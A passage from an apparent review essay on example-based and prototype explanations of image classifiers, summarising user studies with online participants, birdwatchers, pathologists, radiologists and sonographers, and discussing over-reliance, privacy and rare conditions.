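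The experiment by Ramamurthy and colleagues used a similarity model rather than a classifier. Their 41 participants, most of whom worked in data science, engineering or business analytics, predicted whether a sentence encoder would rate two sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Participants did significantly better with analogous pairs of sentences than with prototypes chosen by ProtoDash.

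This was not a fair test of prototypes, because ProtoDash chose them for each sentence separately and the experimenters then paired them in order. Participants could also see the encoder's score for each analogous pair, and the method searches for pairs with nearly the same score as the pair being explained. Participants could often have got the right answer by copying that score, although Ramamurthy and colleagues present evidence that they also used their own judgement.

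#### Photographs and synthetic images

The clearest success in predicting a model's behavior comes from an experiment on units inside a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activated one feature map in an image network. A feature map is a group of units that respond to the same feature at different places in the picture. Participants then predicted the feature map's response to new images, a task in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

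Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with natural images. This advantage held for both experts and lay people, and for most layers of the network. When participants had only one image to learn from, their accuracy with synthetic images fell to 65%, again lower than with natural images.

If a good exemplar is one that helps people judge new cases, this counts against Mann's view that synthetic visualisations come closest to exemplars. But the 82% result shows that people can learn a good deal from synthetic images.

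The experiment does not show which kind of image best explains a class, because a feature map may respond to one texture or shape, while a network's output for "robin" combines many such responses. People may also predict correctly from the wrong feature if it usually appears with the right one in ordinary test images, as with the robins and the watermark.

### Preferences and a recent test of generated prototypes

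People say they value explanations even when the explanations help them little. Participants in HIVE said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk ones such as driving. After the task, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". They lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their scores, and several said they had expected to do better.

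Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, asked participants preference questions and also gave them a choice that had a right answer. Their method explains an existing classifier with generated pictures, so it doesn't need the training data. It adjusts the input to an image generator until the pictures strongly activate one channel of the classifier's features and few others. To explain a classification, it shows pictures for the channels that contributed most. These pictures look like photographs, unlike the surreal images that Mann discusses.

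Participants saw alternative sets of prototypes for an ImageNet photograph and had to choose the set that matched the classification. They were right 73% of the time with ProDG's generated prototypes, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, which both use real photographs. At first sight, this suggests that generated images can work better than real ones.

The comparison is less secure than it appears, because the three results may come from different calculations or even different studies. The standard deviations for ProDG (0.44) and EPIC (0.50) are what single right-or-wrong answers would produce, while the one for InfoDisent (0.15) looks like variation between people's average scores. The participants were unpaid volunteers who filled in an online questionnaire, and each question used only three photographs from ImageNet and three from the bird collection.

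The preference results are closer. When participants chose which method's prototypes best explained the classifier's decision, the average rank was 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC (lower is better). Borycki and colleagues report that InfoDisent differs significantly from both ProDG and EPIC, but that ProDG and EPIC do not differ significantly from each other. That can't be right, because their test applies one threshold to every gap, and the gap between ProDG and EPIC is the largest. They may have misread their diagram, in which a line joins methods that do not differ significantly.

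Even a clear preference would not show that people understand a classifier better. In the robin example, a viewer would probably prefer three clear photographs of red-breasted birds to three blurred corners with a watermark, although only the watermark explains the output.

### What short online experiments cannot show

In HIVE, the average session lasted between 7 and 14 minutes, depending on the method. The 2021 experiment on neighbours and heatmaps gave people five practice questions with feedback before the test. By comparison, Kuhn's students solve problems for years, and Johnny had an afternoon of corrections. People who do poorly after a few minutes might still learn how a classifier tends to behave if they saw many examples with feedback. Short sessions also can't show whether a benefit lasts, since people may stop looking at the examples once the display becomes familiar.

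Online participants also lose nothing by accepting a wrong label for a bird. The experiments contained far more errors than a useful classifier would make, and some participants knew this in advance. People may become less watchful when errors are rare but check more carefully when they are responsible for the result, and the experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

Researchers often exclude participants who do badly, which can bias a comparison if the explanation affects who is excluded. In a study of wild bees, Chiaburu and colleagues dropped anyone who classified fewer than four of ten photographs correctly. This left 41 people who saw only the model's predictions and 34 who also saw explanations. Nguyen and colleagues instead screened people with easier questions, for example by accepting only those who answered them all correctly. That method is better at removing careless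 participants, but the remaining group is probably more attentive than ordinary users.

Kim and colleagues describe their tasks as far from real uses and would rather have tested bird experts who needed to identify birds. The 2021 study did repeat its ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. The groups were tiny, and the researchers were experts on classifiers rather than on the things in the photographs, so their expertise did not help them tell two breeds of dog apart.

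## Studies with clinicians and other intended users

Most participants in the online experiments judged unfamiliar birds and had no use for the answer. A birdwatcher with an identification app or a doctor considering a biopsy needs the right answer and often knows the subject well. Studies with such users are smaller and mostly measure opinions or accuracy rather than how well people understand a model.

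### What birdwatchers want

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Help Me Help the AI*, interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Some were beginners and others had birded for years, and their knowledge of AI ranged from none to professional. Each participant looked at three real identifications, one correct and two wrong. The interviewers showed four explanations of each: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of named features and their weights, and ProtoPNet-style boxes that matched parts of the photograph to prototypes.

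Fourteen of the 20 participants named the prototypes as their favourite. Participants said that they think about birds part by part and that birders teach each other the same way. Whole photographs were less popular. Participants found them easy to understand, but complained that they did not show which features the app had used and added little to the good photographs Merlin already provides. One said, "This kind of tells you nothing." Mann makes a similar objection to unannotated photographs.

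The prototypes also had faults. The boxes cluttered a small screen, and some matches were ambiguous, so one participant had to compare the two patches to work out what they had in common. Others found some prototypes, such as feet, uninteresting because few species differ in their feet. Participants suggested that bird experts and users help choose the prototypes. Kim and colleagues would leave out dull and repeated ones and add captions such as "white stripes across the folded wing".

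This kind of curation is stage setting, and it can make an explanation less faithful. If the network relies on the feet, hiding the foot prototype removes them from the explanation even though they still influence the decision. Developers can avoid this by removing the prototype from the network itself and then remeasuring the network's accuracy.

Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they designed the explanations themselves and told participants they had. The participants' preferences are therefore about the format of the explanations. A real network might have matched patches of background or shown the same wing six times, and participants might have liked those explanations less.

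Fourteen participants also wanted to use explanations to become better at identifying birds. They knew that the app might use different features from an expert, but this did not worry them much. It probably should have, since a feature that works for a network may be useless to a person in the field. One participant warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would harm people trying to learn.

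### Letting pathologists say what counts as similar

A pathologist examining a biopsy may care about the shape of the glands at one moment and the surrounding inflammation at the next, so no fixed measure of similarity will suit her throughout. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built a search program called SMILY that lets her change the measure as she works. A general-purpose network turns each image into 128 numbers, and the program retrieves the closest images from past patients, with their diagnoses. The pathologist can then refine the search in three ways:

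- She can crop the image to the region that matters and search again.
- She can mark useful results. The program averages their latent vectors and searches near the average.
- She can move a slider for a named concept, such as "fused glands".

To make a slider, pathologists label images that contain the concept. A simple classifier finds the boundary between the latent vectors of these images and those of others, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary becomes the concept's vector, V. Setting the slider to s moves the search from q to q + sV. Suppose q is (1, 1), V is (2, 0), and two past cases lie at (1, 2) and (3, 1). The first case is nearer to q, but setting the slider to 0.5 moves the search to (2, 1), which is nearer to the second. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a good direction.

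Twelve pathologists each assessed six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY for three and a plain ranked list for the other three. On seven-point scales, they rated the examples they found with SMILY as more useful (4.7 against 3.7) and the program as more capable (6.0 against 4.7), and all 12 preferred SMILY. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between SMILY and the list, but 72 diagnoses are too few to detect a small difference.

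SMILY doesn't classify anything, so this study concerns how experts use similar cases rather than how well such cases explain a classifier. The pathologists used the tools to investigate the program itself. When it returned something odd, they guessed what it had responded to, cropped that out and searched again. Boge and Mosig recommend this kind of test, which a fixed display of three neighbours does not allow. Some pathologists also used odd results to check themselves, wondering whether the program had detected something they had missed.

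The same tools could encourage confirmation bias. A pathologist who expects a certain grade of cancer can adjust the sliders until the program returns that grade, and one participant worried about doing this. Cai and colleagues found no sign of worse decisions but suggest that future versions could point out refinements the user has not tried.

### Teaching a mammography model where to look

Experts can also influence what the model learns, before anyone sees an explanation. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms and found that it was accurate but relied on regions with no medical relevance. Their own model, IAIA-BL, classifies the edge of a breast mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (spiky), and estimates the chance of cancer from these three scores alone.

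A radiologist marked the parts of the edge that mattered in 30 of the images. During training, an extra loss penalises a prototype for responding outside the marked area in an image of its own class, or anywhere in an image of another class. IAIA-BL also averages the nine highest of 196 patch scores, whereas ProtoPNet uses only the highest. The table compares IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and an ordinary network on 78 test images. The last two rows concern the 5% of pixels that each method highlighted most strongly.

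| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network with GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the type of edge | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Highlighted pixels inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Highlighted pixels inside the radiologist's marks | 41% | 24% | 21% |

IAIA-BL's prototypes responded much more to the mass itself, with no loss of accuracy, but more than half of the highlighted pixels still fell outside the radiologist's marks. These measurements also rely on enlarging the grid of similarity scores, a method that Xu-Darme and colleagues found unreliable for identifying the pixels behind a score. The marks train the model to use a particular region of the image, but they don't specify which feature in that region it should use.

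Barnett and colleagues' model began with 15 prototypes, five for each type of edge. Pruning reduced these to 11 and lowered the AUC by only 0.004. They suggest that experts could prune prototypes that do not correspond to medically relevant features. Pruning a prototype in this model changes the model itself as well as the display.

IAIA-BL predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. However, Barnett and colleagues point out that doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of malignancy, so predictions of 5% and 95% would lead to the same decision. A doctor might gain more from the model's evidence about the mass's edge, which she can check.

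*IAIA-BL*, which presents a prototype-based model for reading mammograms, does not test whether the model helps radiologists, and mentions a study of radiologists using it only as a future possibility. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, nevertheless cites the model as an example of demonstrated "clinical utility". *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* describes a similar model for breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Two radiologists scored five benign and five malignant prototypes from that model, and found the benign ones more clinically acceptable. Such scores can identify prototypes to remove, but they do not measure whether doctors make better decisions with the model.

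### Adding prototypes to a prediction

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measured users' decisions. The paper's network classifies EEG recordings of brain activity from intensive-care patients as seizures, one of four seizure-like patterns, or "other". Many recordings fall between two patterns, so some of the network's prototypes belong to two classes. This is a practical answer to Kuhn's problem of families with no gap between them. Barnett and colleagues also curated the prototypes, allowing only recordings whose labels had been voted on by at least 20 experts.

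Eight clinicians who were not EEG specialists classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. Half were assigned to have help first. The network helped by showing a similar prototype and a bar chart of its predictions. With help, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and every participant improved.

The gain is large, but there was no session with the predictions alone, so it is unclear how much of it came from the prototypes. The recordings were also unusually clear, because Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which experts largely agreed. In the whole dataset, two raters gave the same label only 52% of the time.

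*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a model's estimate from the effect of its explanation. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They saw only the image in the first stage, the image and the model's estimate in the second, and both with an explanation in the third. The model was an adapted ProtoPNet that assigns each fetus to an age range, usually about two weeks wide. Its explanations showed four prototypes, which accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average.

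| Shown to participants | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| Image and model's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The model's estimate greatly reduced the error. The error fell further with explanations, but not by a statistically significant amount. The ten published changes between the second and third stages give a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the explanations could have had a useful benefit or done a small harm. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could also account for some of the improvement. If the EEG prototypes had a similarly small effect, most of the gain in that study came from the predictions.

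#### Different people, different effects

Individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, six people became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. People who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve, with a correlation of −0.74 between their rating and the change in their error. But nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about participants before the third stage, including their age, experience and attitudes to AI, predicted who would benefit.

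Even the improvements are weak evidence that participants understood the prototypes. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants could usually improve just by following it more closely. When explanations appeared, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second participant had stopped looking at the model's predictions and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

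Nicolson and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model with the weight of advice,

(first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

If a sonographer first estimates 230 days, the model predicts 210, and she changes her estimate to 215, the weight she gives the model's prediction is 15/20 = 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, a difference that was not significant.

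She should move towards the model's estimate only if it was closer to the true age than her first answer. If the true age is 200 days, moving from 230 to 215 is appropriate reliance, because the model's estimate of 210 was closer. Staying at 230 would be under-reliance. If the model's estimate had been 240, moving towards it would have been over-reliance. By this standard, people relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The online experiments found more over-reliance, probably in part because so many of the labels shown were wrong.

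### What experts bring to an explanation

Expertise supplies some of what lay participants lacked. One Merlin user noticed that the heatmap for a misidentified marsh wren did not highlight the areas that distinguish kinds of wren, such as the white eyebrow that a marsh wren has and a house wren lacks. Someone who had never looked closely at wrens would not have noticed that the heatmap left out the eyebrow.

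However, this is knowledge about wrens, and the network may tell them apart in another way. Pathologists often explained SMILY's odd results by pointing to something they could see and name. "Must have been picking up on some of these single nuclei," one said. That may have been right, but a general-purpose network was not trained as pathologists are, and it may have matched the images on other features.

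Experts notice when a model's comparisons look wrong. A participant in the ultrasound study complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, in areas too obscured to assess by eye, and added, "but maybe the algorithm can". The participant recognised that the model might use different criteria but could not find out what they were. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring structures such as the head and are not trained to judge it from an image's appearance, so the study tested people who knew the anatomy but had no established visual criteria.

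An explanation that matches an expert's own criteria may be more dangerous when the model is wrong. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiologists used Proto-Caps, a model that scores visual features defined by people and shows a prototype for each one. The radiologists found the explanations helpful because they reflected their own way of making decisions, but more explanation could increase their confidence in wrong predictions. This effect fits the online results on over-reliance, though six people are too few to estimate its size.

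Karolczak and Stefanowski see it as an advantage that prototype explanations match how doctors think. Doctors reason with "illness scripts", mental prototypes of how a disease typically presents, and a displayed prototype can give them something more concrete to compare with a patient. However, a radiologist who sees her own criteria on the screen has less reason to ask whether the model uses other criteria.

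Training a model to use medical criteria, as IAIA-BL's developers tried to do, is a better solution because it makes the expert's natural reading more likely to be correct. The EEG and ultrasound studies did not test whether clinicians could predict the model's output, so they don't show whether expertise helps people understand a model or only helps them judge the case in front of them.

### Patients' data and rare conditions

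Explanations that use real training cases show one person's data to explain a decision about another. Karolczak and Stefanowski list privacy among the open problems for prototype explanations. Removing names may not be enough, because a row of data with an age, an occupation and an unusual diagnosis could identify someone in a small town. A patch of a mammogram reveals much less. A nearest case is also usually shown with its label, which in medicine may be the patient's diagnosis.

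The privacy risk is probably greatest for influential cases, since methods that rank cases by influence tend to select outliers. In Koh and Liang's hospital example, the explanation for one child's prediction depended on the records of four other children. A hospital developer may have permission to see those records, but a patient who asks about her own result does not.

Developers could show only cases whose patients have agreed, or draw prototypes from a small, reviewed collection, but both make a close match to the new case less likely. Generated images like ProDG's don't show a real case directly, but they also don't correspond to a particular training case, and a generator trained on patients' images might still produce something close to one of them.

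Rare conditions create the opposite problem, because there may be no good case to show. Cai and colleagues note that doctors have used image search to refresh their knowledge of rare cases, so doctors particularly want examples of them. Yet marking examples sometimes made SMILY's results worse, and one reason was that the first results had contained no good examples to mark. Textbook images could fill these gaps for a doctor who wants to learn about a disease, but they would not explain a model that was not trained on them.

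A classifier's output can also hide a gap in its prototypes. IAIA-BL's developers had only 41 images of masses with microlobulated edges, which have many small lobes, so they left that type out. The model's probabilities for the remaining three types always add up to 100%, so it would still assign a microlobulated mass to one of them and display the best matches among 11 prototypes of other kinds of edge. A doctor might recognise that none of them fits. A safer display would warn her when even the best match was unusually distant.

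### No evidence from routine use

None of these studies followed people who used example-based explanations in their ordinary work. Merlin's users knew the app well, but they saw the explanations only in an interview. The pathologists used SMILY for an afternoon's worth of cases, and the EEG study had two sessions. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they captured only immediate reactions, whereas a clinician might use such a tool for months or years. After the three stages, ultrasound study participants' average comfort with using machine learning for this task in their own practice had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

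Benefits found in a study may not carry over to a clinic. *IAIA-BL* cites an influential 2015 study of computer-aided detection, earlier mammography software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists. The study found that these systems did not improve diagnosis in practice, although clinics had already adopted them widely.
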